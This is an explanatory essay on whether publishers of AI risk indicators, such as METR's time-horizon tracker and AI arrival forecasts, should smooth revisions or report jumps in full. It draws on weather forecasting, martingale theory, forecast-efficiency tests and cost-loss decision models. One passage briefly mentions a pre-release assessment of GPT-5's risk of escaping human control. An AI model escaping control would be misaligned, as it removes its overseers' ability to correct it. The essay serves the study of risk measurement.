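# Should AI risk early-warning indicators smooth their revisions or report every jump?

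## What an AI risk indicator is and why its readings jump

An AI risk indicator is a number or level that an organisation publishes to show how near some danger from artificial intelligence is. It may be a test score, a forecast date, or a statement of whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Governments, companies and journalists follow these readings, which occasionally change sharply between updates. The publisher then has to choose whether to report the whole change at once or in smaller steps.

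In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to choose whether to smooth or report a jump. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In mid-January the longest horizon on the list was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by early March its estimated horizon was about twelve hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative, but did not take the twelve-hour estimate literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,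 so the lower end was close to the old record.

METR published the estimate and the interval instead of waiting for better tests or reporting a figure closer to the old trend. This followed its stated policy of publishing once a model is public and it has a figure it can stand behind. Another publisher might have hesitated for fear of the public reaction. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the result "turned the dial from feverish to panicked".

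A revision is the difference between two successive published values for the same quantity or event. A jump is a revision that is unusually large for its series, and a flip-flop is a jump followed by a jump back. Smoothing means publishing a smaller change than the publisher's current best estimate implies.

### Who publishes indicators, and who uses them

In an evaluation tracker such as METR's list, the publisher gives many models the same tests and reports the scores. The research group Epoch AI keeps another, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number per model. A high reading on such a tracker is a sign of ability, but it can mislead about how well a model will do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the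 top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Trackers have many kinds of readers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing screenshots of METR's chart, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of the science. Many of these readers want only a general sense of how fast AI is progressing. Others, such as officials and safety teams, have to decide what protections a given model needs. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and has piloted risk assessments with several of the leading AI companies.

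Arrival forecasts give a date or a probability for some future milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revises its forecasts roughly every quarter, and policymakers can use them to judge how long they have to prepare. These forecasts partly depend on the trackers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would take over coding. A bad tracker reading can therefore make a forecast jump, and a reader who sees both numbers move may count the same evidence twice.

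A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The company is the main reader of this indicator, since it must decide whether to release a model and with what protections. The reading shows only whether the model has reached the threshold, so a small change in the evidence can flip it. *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain* (Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the same effect with an invented series of forecasts for the river Severn, in which the predicted water level is above the warning line one day and below it the next, over four days. Some of this switching can come from reducing a continuous quantity to a yes or no, but the warning depends on that yes or no.

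Finally, risk statements are judgments in words about how dangerous a particular model is. The company or an outside assessor may write them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one such assessment, made before OpenAI released GPT-5, of the catastrophic risk of that model or its near successors escaping human control. Regulators and outside researchers read these statements to decide whether to accept a release as safe. A jump in this kind of indicator is a change of wording from one model to the next, so it is harder to measure and more open to dispute.

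### Three causes of a jump

The first thing to ask about a jump is what produced it, because the right response depends on the answer.

A reading sometimes jumps because the world has changed or because the publisher has learned something about it. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers forward into 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

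Sometimes the measurement is noisy. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose text is public. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of research tasks.

Readings also sometimes jump because the publisher changes its method or corrects a mistake. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a statistical error, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, though the models themselves had not changed.

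If a reading jumps because of news, the publisher should report the new number. If the jump is noise, the new reading should be weighed against the old ones. A correction requires publishing a new number, explaining the change and recalculating the back series, or readers will mistake a change in the arithmetic for a change in AI. In practice, these causes are mixed. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons included data from newly tested models, which is news, a switch to METR's enlarged set of tasks, for which METR (2026) had re-estimated 14 models in January, and a change of mind about how long a horizon such automation requires. The date alone doesn't show how much each reason contributed, but the published list lets readers try to estimate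 it.

Readings tend to be noisiest at the top of the scale, where they matter most. METR had few very long tasks, and in May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

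Some quantities on the same chart are much steadier than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by about as much as one person's times differ from another's. So a publisher who dislikes jumps can put the growth rate in the headline and the individual readings underneath, without altering either.

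### Smoothing and filtering

New readings are noisy, so an indicator should not follow each one. People often use this argument to defend smoothing, but it supports filtering, which means weighing a noisy new measurement against earlier evidence to reach the best estimate, then publishing that estimate in full.

Suppose a tracker has put a model's horizon at 10 hours, then tests the same model again and gets 16. The model has not changed, so the gap comes from measurement error. If the two figures are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate lies halfway, at 13. The general rule is

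new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate), where K = V_old / (V_old + V_new)

and V_old and V_new are the error variances of the old estimate and the new reading (variance is the square of the typical error). With equal variances K is one half. If the new test's typical error is twice that of the old estimate, K is one fifth and the best estimate is 11.2 hours.

A publisher who filters prints 13 in the first case and 11.2 in the second. A publisher who smooths also calculates 13 in the first case but prints 11, planning to move to 13 next time. If a company has promised extra safeguards at 12 hours, the choice between printing 13 and 11 determines whether it acts now or at the next update.

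The two practices can look identical from outside, since both turn a reading of 16 into something lower. They differ in whether the printed figure is the one the publisher would bet on. But even an honest publisher who filters can lag behind events by keeping K too small. When the quantity may have moved since the last reading, as the record horizon does whenever a company releases a stronger model, the publisher should trust the old estimate less and use a larger K.

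### Why look to the weather

Meteorologists have worked on this question the longest. A modern forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and computes how it will change. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow, so forecasting centres run their model many times from slightly different starting states. Together the runs are called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 30 of 50 members show rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast is roughly a 60% chance of rain. A few hours later, the centre repeats the process with new observations, and the new ensemble may differ from the last.

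*Jumpiness*, a guidance page from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), follows one such series, for the temperature in Paris on 8 December 2016. The earliest forecasts gave 5 or 6°C. About ten days ahead they dropped to around −2°C, three days later they were back at about +6°C, and then they settled near +4°C. Flood forecasts can jump even more. Pappenberger and colleagues give an example from the European Flood Alert System in which the number of members above a high alert level, out of 51, changed by 35 between two forecasts issued twelve hours apart.

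Jumps in a model's forecasts don't necessarily mean the model is bad. Pappenberger and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect physics would jump, because its starting data would still contain errors. The weather models of the 1980s were steadier than later ones because they were too crude to respond to small differences in the starting data. Lowering a modern model's resolution could make it more consistent, but it would forecast less well. For the same reason, the steadiness of a risk indicator is not enough to show that it is trustworthy.

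The weather record is useful because it contains many forecasts that can be checked against what happened. A centre that runs its model twice a day produces about thirty forecasts for a single date over fifteen days, and each can then be compared with the temperature measured on that date. With years of these comparisons, researchers can check whether jumpy forecasts do worse than steady ones and how much accuracy is lost by damping the jumps. They also have a practical motive, because Richardson (2024), a doctoral thesis on ensemble forecasts, names jumpiness as a key issue limiting the uptake of such forecasts.

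### The case for each side

The argument for reporting every jump is that smoothing makes the indicator less accurate. ECMWF says that to minimise error over a long period, "one should always follow the latest forecast". It also rates a weighted average of recent runs, with most weight on the newest, above the newest run alone, so its advice is best read as "follow the latest best estimate". A forecaster who trims a jump may need an even larger revision later if the next run moves further in the same direction. Smoothing also raises a problem of honesty, because readers assume a published number is what the publisher believes. A falsely calm series is harmful too, because it makes people more confident than the evidence justifies.

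With AI, the delay caused by smoothing could make a warning arrive too late. Lifland and colleagues thought the matter urgent, so they released their November forecast quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors. If they had spread the change over four quarterly updates, the last would have come out in August 2027, well into the year in which they expected the event, and possibly after the event itself.

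The argument for smoothing is that it helps people who have to act on a forecast. Some precautions are expensive or hard to undo, so reporting every jump can harm a user who takes them on Monday, cancels on Tuesday and needs them again on Wednesday. That user may also stop listening. ECMWF accepts that forecasters who don't follow every jump will lose some accuracy, and defends the trade because customers who keep their trust are more likely to take the right action in the end: "This is psychology not statistics." AI forecasters know the problem. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in press reports about its revisions. One of the headlines in question described a leading expert as delaying the "possible destruction of humanity".

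ECMWF asserts that jumps reduce trust, without measuring the effect. Some practices that people cite in favour of smoothing also have a narrower purpose. The European Flood Alert System, as Pappenberger and colleagues describe it, issued an alert only after three consecutive forecasts had crossed the danger threshold. The rule cut false alarms and missed few real floods, though it did lead to under-forecasting. But it applied only to alerts and did not require anyone to change the forecast. A centre can publish today's probability in full while it waits for a third forecast before issuing an alert.

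The main difficulty in applying this to AI is that AI risk forecasts can seldom be checked against a clear outcome. The milestone in the November forecast is the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best researchers and have no AI. No company has to make that choice, and outsiders could dispute for years whether the milestone has been reached. A warning may also lead to safeguards that prevent the harm, and the record then looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Floods are an intermediate case because they are rare enough that forecasters struggle to validate their models, but it is clear afterwards whether the river rose.

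Even the size of a jump in an AI indicator is open to argument. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase. The move from five hours to twelve is an increase of seven hours, or about one and a quarter doublings, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous the newer model is. Forecasts of a tracker's future readings can be checked, as Cotra's can at the end of 2026, but they test how well someone can predict the tracker, not how well the tracker follows the risk.

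## Theory: what an honest series of revisions looks like

Outsiders can seldom check an AI risk forecast against an outcome, but they can check its successive values against one another. Someone who uses evidence properly can change a forecast only in certain ways, even if the outcome is never known. Given enough revisions, a reader can use these limits to tell whether a publisher is smoothing its revisions or overreacting to noise.

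### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Take an event that will either happen or not, and let X equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's probability today, p₀, is the average value of X given everything known today. Tomorrow's probability, p₁, will be the average of X given that information plus whatever arrives overnight. The forecaster doesn't know what will arrive, but can average p₁ over all the possible news, weighting each item by how likely it looks today. This average of averages covers every possibility once, so it is just the average of X given today's information:

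E[p₁ | today] = E[ E[X | tomorrow] | today ] = E[X | today] = p₀

In an honest series of revisions, the expected revision is zero, and nothing the forecaster already knows, including the earlier revisions, helps predict the next one. A forecaster who expects to raise the number next week should therefore raise it now. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

The proof applies to probabilities and to the average of a fixed quantity. It does not apply to medians, which AI forecasters often publish for arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and next month's news will settle which. The median is 2028 now. It has a 60% chance of staying there and a 40% chance of jumping to 2040, so the expected revision is almost five years, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. The proof also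 does not apply to METR's record time horizon, which should rise predictably because each record belongs to a new model.

### Carlsmith's argument about AI risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the principle to his own field in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people grew much more worried about catastrophe from AI each time a better model came out, even when they had expected the improvement.

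Carlsmith first points out that the direction of a revision can be predictable, contrary to a common belief. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. You will probably revise upwards by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that you will revise downwards by 32. Weighted by their probabilities, these revisions are +6.4 and −6.4 points, so the average revision is zero.

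If a distant model doesn't feel real to you, you may underestimate how much it will change your forecast. You might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise your probability of catastrophe only to 20%, which gives 18% today. If you will in fact jump to 50% when you meet it, you can lose money. You might agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell someone a $30 ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 at that point, but you will value it at $50.

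Carlsmith thinks he made this error himself. He had once put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant AI systems existing by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems are built. He expected to be more frightened when facing such machines than an 8% risk would justify, so by his own reasoning the 5% was too low.

The martingale property also means that the chance of a probability ever growing x-fold can't exceed 1/x. If you are at 2% and think you have a one in ten chance of reaching 20%, that possibility alone accounts for the whole 2%. So if a publisher's estimate rises tenfold, either it received news that it should have given at most a one in ten chance, or its old estimate was too low. Carlsmith still thinks that someone who was at 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops" rather than stay near the old number.

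### Nordhaus's test

Economists had been testing forecasters on the same principle since the 1980s. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if it makes full use of the information in past forecasts. The test takes successive forecasts of one fixed event, such as inflation in a given year, and asks whether each revision helps to predict the next:

next revision = a + b × last revision + error

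A weakly efficient forecaster's past revisions don't help predict the next one. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation between revisions, meaning that upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions.

Smoothing produces exactly this pattern. Suppose a publisher's best estimate is 60% but its last published figure was 20%, and its habit is to close a quarter of the gap at each update. It publishes 30%. If nothing new happens it will publish 37.5% next time, then about 43%. In general, if s is the fraction of the gap that the publisher closes,

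next published revision = (1 − s) × last published revision + s × (next change in the best estimate)

Because the change in the best estimate averages zero, Nordhaus's b is 1 − s, or 0.75 here. A reader who knows the smoothing rule can recover the best estimate by dividing the published change of 10 points by a quarter and adding the result to 20%, which gives 60%. Readers who don't make this correction see only 30%.

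A positive b does not prove that anyone smoothed on purpose. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. News took a long time to enter the forecasts, which Nordhaus and Durlauf thought was consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes. But forecasters who were slow to take in news would produce much the same pattern. So would a consensus whose members each react fully to the same news but in different months, because the average then moves in steps. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections* (Arai, 2014) found that the projections of US Federal Reserve policymakers generally passed efficiency tests for inflation but often failed them for unemployment. The same people made both sets of projections, so a general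 preference for steady numbers is a less likely explanation.

The test also needs a lot of data. The Bank of England paper *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* used about 23 monthly forecasts for each of only seven inflation outcomes. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggested pooling revisions across events to make the test stronger. An AI forecaster who updates quarterly produces three usable pairs of revisions in the first year and four in each year after that.

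Smoothing is also harder to detect in forecasts of catastrophe, because we can only study series in which the catastrophe hasn't happened. One reader of Carlsmith's essay imagines someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing doom each year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person's estimate should fall slightly each year that passes without doom, to balance the small chance of a jump to 100%. The series we can study will contain those falls but not the jump, so a slow downward drift in a catastrophe forecast is weak evidence of smoothing.

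### What smoothing costs

The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If the publisher's best estimate is p and it publishes q, the penalty it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is unavoidable because it reflects the uncertainty of the event. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for publishing something other than p, and it is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

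When the best estimate is 60% and the publisher reports 30%, the unavoidable part of the expected penalty is 0.24 and smoothing adds 0.3², or 0.09. The total of 0.33 is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the publisher then reports 40%, 50% and 60% over the next three updates and no more news arrives, the extra penalties across all four reports add up to 0.14.

Because the penalty for smoothing grows with the square of the gap, light smoothing adds very little. Publishing 55% instead of 60% adds only 0.0025. A publisher can therefore avoid fussy one-point changes without much harm to its average score, although even a small trim matters to a user whose decision threshold lies between the two figures. Smoothing raises the penalty most on large jumps, which are the ones that tempt publishers to smooth.

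### How far one reading should move the estimate

All this assumes that the publisher knows its best estimate. To get one from a noisy test, a tracker needs the filtering weight K from the introduction, which comes from a short calculation. Write P and R for the error variances of the old estimate and the new reading. If the tracker moves a fraction K of the way to the new reading, the error variance of the result is

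(1 − K)²P + K²R

Raising K lets in more measurement noise and removes more of the old error. The total is smallest where −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0, which gives

K = P / (P + R)

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure their errors in doublings. Suppose a tracker's estimate of a model's horizon is 10 hours, with a typical error of half a doubling, so P = 0.25. A test then measures it at 40 hours, which is two doublings higher. If the test's typical error is one doubling, R = 1 and K = 0.2, and the estimate rises by 0.4 doublings, to about 13 hours. If the test's typical error is a quarter of a doubling, R = 0.0625 and K = 0.8, and the estimate rises by 1.6 doublings, to about 30 hours.

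A surprise this large should also lead the tracker to recheck its assumptions. With the precise test, the typical gap between expectation and reading would be √(0.25 + 0.0625), or about 0.56 doublings. The gap here is two doublings, more than three and a half times as large. Either something very unlikely happened or the old estimate was less certain than the tracker assumed. In the second case, P was too small and the horizon estimate should move by more than 1.6 doublings.

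Nordhaus's test can show whether the weight K is about right. With the correct weight, the next reading is as likely to be above the tracker's estimate as below it, and b is zero. If K is too small, the tracker lags and b is positive. A tracker that publishes each raw measurement of an unchanged model will have a b of about −½, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. Reporting every raw reading therefore fails the test, as smoothing does, but in the opposite direction.

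People are bad at choosing K by feel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A tracker whose staff chose K this way would move too far on the noisy test above and not far enough on the precise one. This is a good reason to write down the measurement error, and the rule for using it, before the result comes in.

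### Testing for too much movement

A forecaster who keeps changing their mind should be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, made this idea exact. They measure movement by adding up the squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For one revision, a little algebra gives

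(p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)] = (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right side, 2p₀ − 1 is known today and p₀ − p₁ averages zero, so the right side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, for any number of revisions and any kind of news.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

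An AI risk estimate that goes 20%, 60%, 20%, 60% has a movement of 0.48, because each jump of 40 points adds 0.16. A forecaster starting at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16 and should expect at most that much movement over the whole life of the forecast. This forecast has already moved three times that much, and it is less certain than at the start.

Some rational forecasters will exceed 0.16, because it is an average. Movement can't be negative, so at most one in three can move at least three times the average. The 1/x limit gives a stricter bound for a series that goes back and forth, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out with a different example. A forecast at 20% has at most a 1/3 chance of reaching 60%. Going back to 20% means that the probability of safety doubles from 40% to 80%, which has at most a 1/2 chance. A second rise to 60% again has at most a 1/3 chance, so the whole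 sequence has at most a 1 in 18 chance. That is suspicious in a series picked in advance. But an organisation that publishes 50 forecasts could honestly produce two or three like it, and a critic looking for the jumpiest series will find them.

A single calm series proves even less. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, his probability has climbed to 100% in tiny steps with almost no measured movement. A smoothed series could look the same. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the series before relying on the usual statistical test. That takes about 19 series if each starts at 20% and runs until the outcome is known.

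With enough data, the method can detect excess movement. In about 300 geopolitical questions put to more than three thousand forecasters between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were about equal once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So a series that reports every jump can pass the test. The tournament forecasters moved too much while most of Nordhaus's institutions moved too little, and I see no safe default for AI forecasters, who resemble both.

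Noise matters most for publishers who update often. If a published probability typically has a random error of 5 points, each update adds about 0.005 of spurious movement, and 30 updates add 0.15. That is nearly all the movement allowed for a forecast that started at 20%.

The method can also test revisions to quantities such as an arrival year, but only if the forecaster publishes a measure of uncertainty, such as an interval, with the date. Otherwise, nobody can say how much movement is too much. The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's mean date has a standard deviation of four years, the variance is 16, so a single four-year revision produces as much squared movement as they should expect in total.

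Passing is a modest achievement all the same. A forecaster who ignores half the evidence, and reacts correctly to the rest, will pass.

### Two meanings of consistency

Meteorologists use "consistency" in two senses that conflict here. Run-to-run consistency means that successive forecasts of the same event differ little. The other sense comes from Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps someone make a better decision.

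Suppose a publisher's last estimate was 20% and it now believes 60%. Publishing 60% is consistent in Murphy's sense, because the forecast matches the publisher's belief, but inconsistent from run to run. Publishing 30% would make the change smaller but misstate that belief. Defenders of smoothing usually mean run-to-run consistency when they talk about consistency, but their argument is about value, the benefit of a forecast to its users. A publisher could address that argument by explaining a jump better, without publishing a probability it doesn't believe.

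### Why forecasters smooth anyway

Some forecasters smooth their revisions because customers want it. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quotes Nordhaus's account of one forecaster who feared that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

Others may revise too little to protect their reputations, but when Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested this explanation in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, the data went against it. In their theory, clients judge a forecaster by the series of forecasts they see before the outcome. If able forecasters have good information early, they need only small revisions later. A less able forecaster can then look able by revising less than the evidence warrants, though this makes the forecasts less accurate. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that the actual biases were typical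 of forecasters with large errors, whom nobody would want to imitate, and concluded that the forecasters were more likely making honest mistakes.

Prendergast and Stole, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), model a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early in a career, the manager exaggerates reactions to private information, because a bold reaction suggests that the information is good. Later, the manager becomes too reluctant to change course, because a big change would amount to admitting that earlier decisions were wrong. If the same holds for organisations, we would expect a new AI tracker to overstate its jumps and an established one to damp them. Nordhaus's b would then start negative and turn positive as the tracker aged.

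These motives call for different remedies. Customers who dislike jumps might accept them with a better explanation. A publisher worried about looking foolish needs readers who judge it on a long record, and forecasters who are just slow need a better method.

### Training models to revise less

Machine-learning researchers have recently begun to train forecasting models to produce steadier forecasts. Training normally penalizes inaccuracy. Van Belle and colleagues add a second penalty for the distance between successive forecasts of the same period, which they can apply more heavily to the extremes of the forecast than to the middle, or the reverse. On two datasets, their method reduced instability without a substantial loss of accuracy.

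The effect of such a penalty is easy to see with a single probability. Suppose the publisher minimises

(q − p)² + c(q − q_old)²

where q_old is the last published figure and c is the weight on steadiness. The answer is q = (p + c × q_old) / (1 + c). With a best estimate of 60%, an old figure of 20% and c = 3, the publisher should print 30%. The smoother in the earlier example was thus behaving as if steadiness mattered three times as much as accuracy. The inaccuracy penalty alone is proper, but the sum of the two is not, because the forecaster now does best by printing something it doesn't believe.

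Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *On Forecast Stability*, get the same effect without retraining, by averaging a finished forecast with the previously published one. A weight of 0.75 on the old figure again turns 60% into 30%. On some of their four datasets, the result was both steadier and more accurate than the original, and on the others it was much steadier and slightly less accurate. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a standard statistical model on hourly data with a combined score for accuracy and steadiness. Its forecasts for a given hour varied 15.8% less. The squared error rose by 3.9% one step ahead but fell from the third step onwards, by up to 6%.

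If smoothing a best estimate always makes it less accurate, these forecasts probably improved because the originals were not best estimates but noisy ones, and averaging filtered out some of the noise. The results are a good reason for a tracker to check whether its own figures are too noisy.

Van Belle and colleagues also use an invented example to show that steadiness matters apart from accuracy. Two forecasters predict demand for a product three times and are equally accurate each time. One starts too high or too low and approaches actual demand from the same side, while the other overshoots it at every revision. A firm that places and adjusts orders early earns up to 3.5% more with the steady forecaster. But anyone who knew either pattern could work out the remaining error after the first revision and remove it. Both forecasters fail Nordhaus's test, the steady one with a positive b and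 the jumpy one with a negative b. The firm would do better with a forecaster who had corrected the error, so the example is little help in deciding whether to smooth a forecast without such a pattern.

A penalty on all revisions also discourages the useful ones. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) describes a heat wave that pushes a forecast of electricity demand from 45 to 65 gigawatts. The grid operator needs that revision in time to start reserve plants, and without it there could be blackouts. The paper's measure of excess volatility therefore uses the eventual outcome to separate revisions that improved accuracy from those that harmed it. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier index, by Ehret, that also uses the outcome, counting how often a series moves away from it or swings from one side of it to the other. The flip-flop index used in weather forecasting, by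 contrast, uses only the forecasts.

However, a score based on the outcome can misjudge a single series. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines a traveller on a river that may have a waterfall somewhere ahead. Each quiet mile rightly lowers the estimated chance of a waterfall. If there turns out to be one at the very end, every revision moved the estimate away from the truth, and the score would count them all as harmful. Averaging over many series addresses this problem, and Potosnak and colleagues had 16 datasets of them, but someone forecasting a single AI catastrophe has only one series.

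## Decision models: what a jump costs the person who must act

The scores in the last section measure how close a forecast comes to the outcome. To find out how much a jump harms the people who act on the forecast, we need a model of how they turn it into an action.

### The cost-loss model

The simplest such model in meteorology is the cost-loss model, which the ECMWF lecture paper *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, explain it with the organiser of an event planned for Saturday. Cancelling in advance costs C, whatever the weather turns out to be. Going ahead costs nothing if the weather is good and L if it is bad. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when

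pL > C, or p > C/L

If cancelling costs £2,000 and bad weather on the day would cost £6,000, the organiser's decision threshold is one third.

In this model, the effect of a jump depends less on its size than on whether it crosses the threshold at which the organiser would cancel. A move from 40% to 90% doesn't change the plan, because the organiser would have cancelled at 40%, but a move from 32% to 35% does. Someone with different costs has a different threshold, so a revision that is harmless to one user can overturn another's decision.

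The model can also be used to calculate the cost of smoothing. In the last section's example, the publisher's best estimate was 60%, but it reported 30%. The organiser who trusts the reported figure goes ahead, which costs £3,600 on average, while cancelling would have cost £2,000. Smoothing would have cost nothing extra to an organiser with a threshold of 20% or 70%, because both figures lead to the same decision.

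*Predictability and economic value* points out that the model is limited because it assumes users can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their average long-run expense. Neither assumption suits a catastrophe that could happen only once. The model also needs calibrated probabilities. Smith (2015), in *Integrating Information, Misinformation and Desire*, argues that even the best weather forecasts don't meet this requirement, although they contain more information than historical averages do. AI forecasters have far fewer past outcomes to calibrate against, so for them C/L is at best a rough guide.

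### Why a user may ignore a small crossing

The organiser cancels only once, but many other precautions, such as extra staff to monitor how people use an AI model, can be stopped and restarted. Each change has its own cost. Economists including Millner and Heyen (2017) have studied decision-makers who pay to adjust their plans as forecasts are updated.

Suppose protection costs 2 per period, being unprotected during a period of danger costs 6, and each switch on or off costs 1. Without the switching cost, a user should protect whenever the probability of danger, p, exceeds 2/6, or 33%. With it, an unprotected user who looks one period ahead compares 2 + 1 with 6p, and should start protecting only when p exceeds 50%. A user who is already protected compares 2 with 6p + 1, and should stop only when p is below about 17%. Between 17% and 50%, the best choice is to carry on as before.

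A user who sees the probability rise from 30% to 40% may therefore be right to do nothing, even though it has crossed C/L. If the new level is likely to last, however, the user can spread the switching cost over more periods. Over ten periods, a switching cost of 1 adds only 0.1 to the cost of each, and the threshold for starting falls to 35%, so a rise to 40% is worth acting on. The user therefore needs to know whether the next few forecasts are likely to reverse a jump.

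A rule has hysteresis if it switches an alert on at one value and off only at a clearly lower one. In the calculation above, the gap between the two values exists because switching is burdensome, and it should be wider when the burden is greater.

In the best-known attempt to measure what jumpiness costs, McLay (2011) fed more and less jumpy sequences of ensemble forecasts to a simulated decision-maker. The jumpier sequences led to the greatest total expense. Richardson, who describes the experiment, takes it as qualitative support for the view that jumpy forecasts are harder for users to manage. It is weaker support for smoothing. A forecasting system that jumps less because it has better observations saves its users money through both fewer changes of plan and better information. A publisher who holds back part of a revision may also save users money through fewer changes of plan, but gives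 them worse information.

### Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

Users can often put off a decision. Jewson and colleagues extend their example to an organiser who can cancel on Thursday for C₂, or wait for Friday's forecast and cancel then for a higher fee, C₁. Once Friday comes, the ordinary rule applies, and the organiser cancels if the probability exceeds C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser needs two further quantities. One is p′, the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make them cancel. The other is p̂, the chance of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast is not that bad. Waiting costs C₁ in the first case and p̂L on average in the second, so the organiser should cancel on Thursday if

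C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Thursday's probability of bad weather does not appear in the formula. It matters only through what it implies about Friday's.

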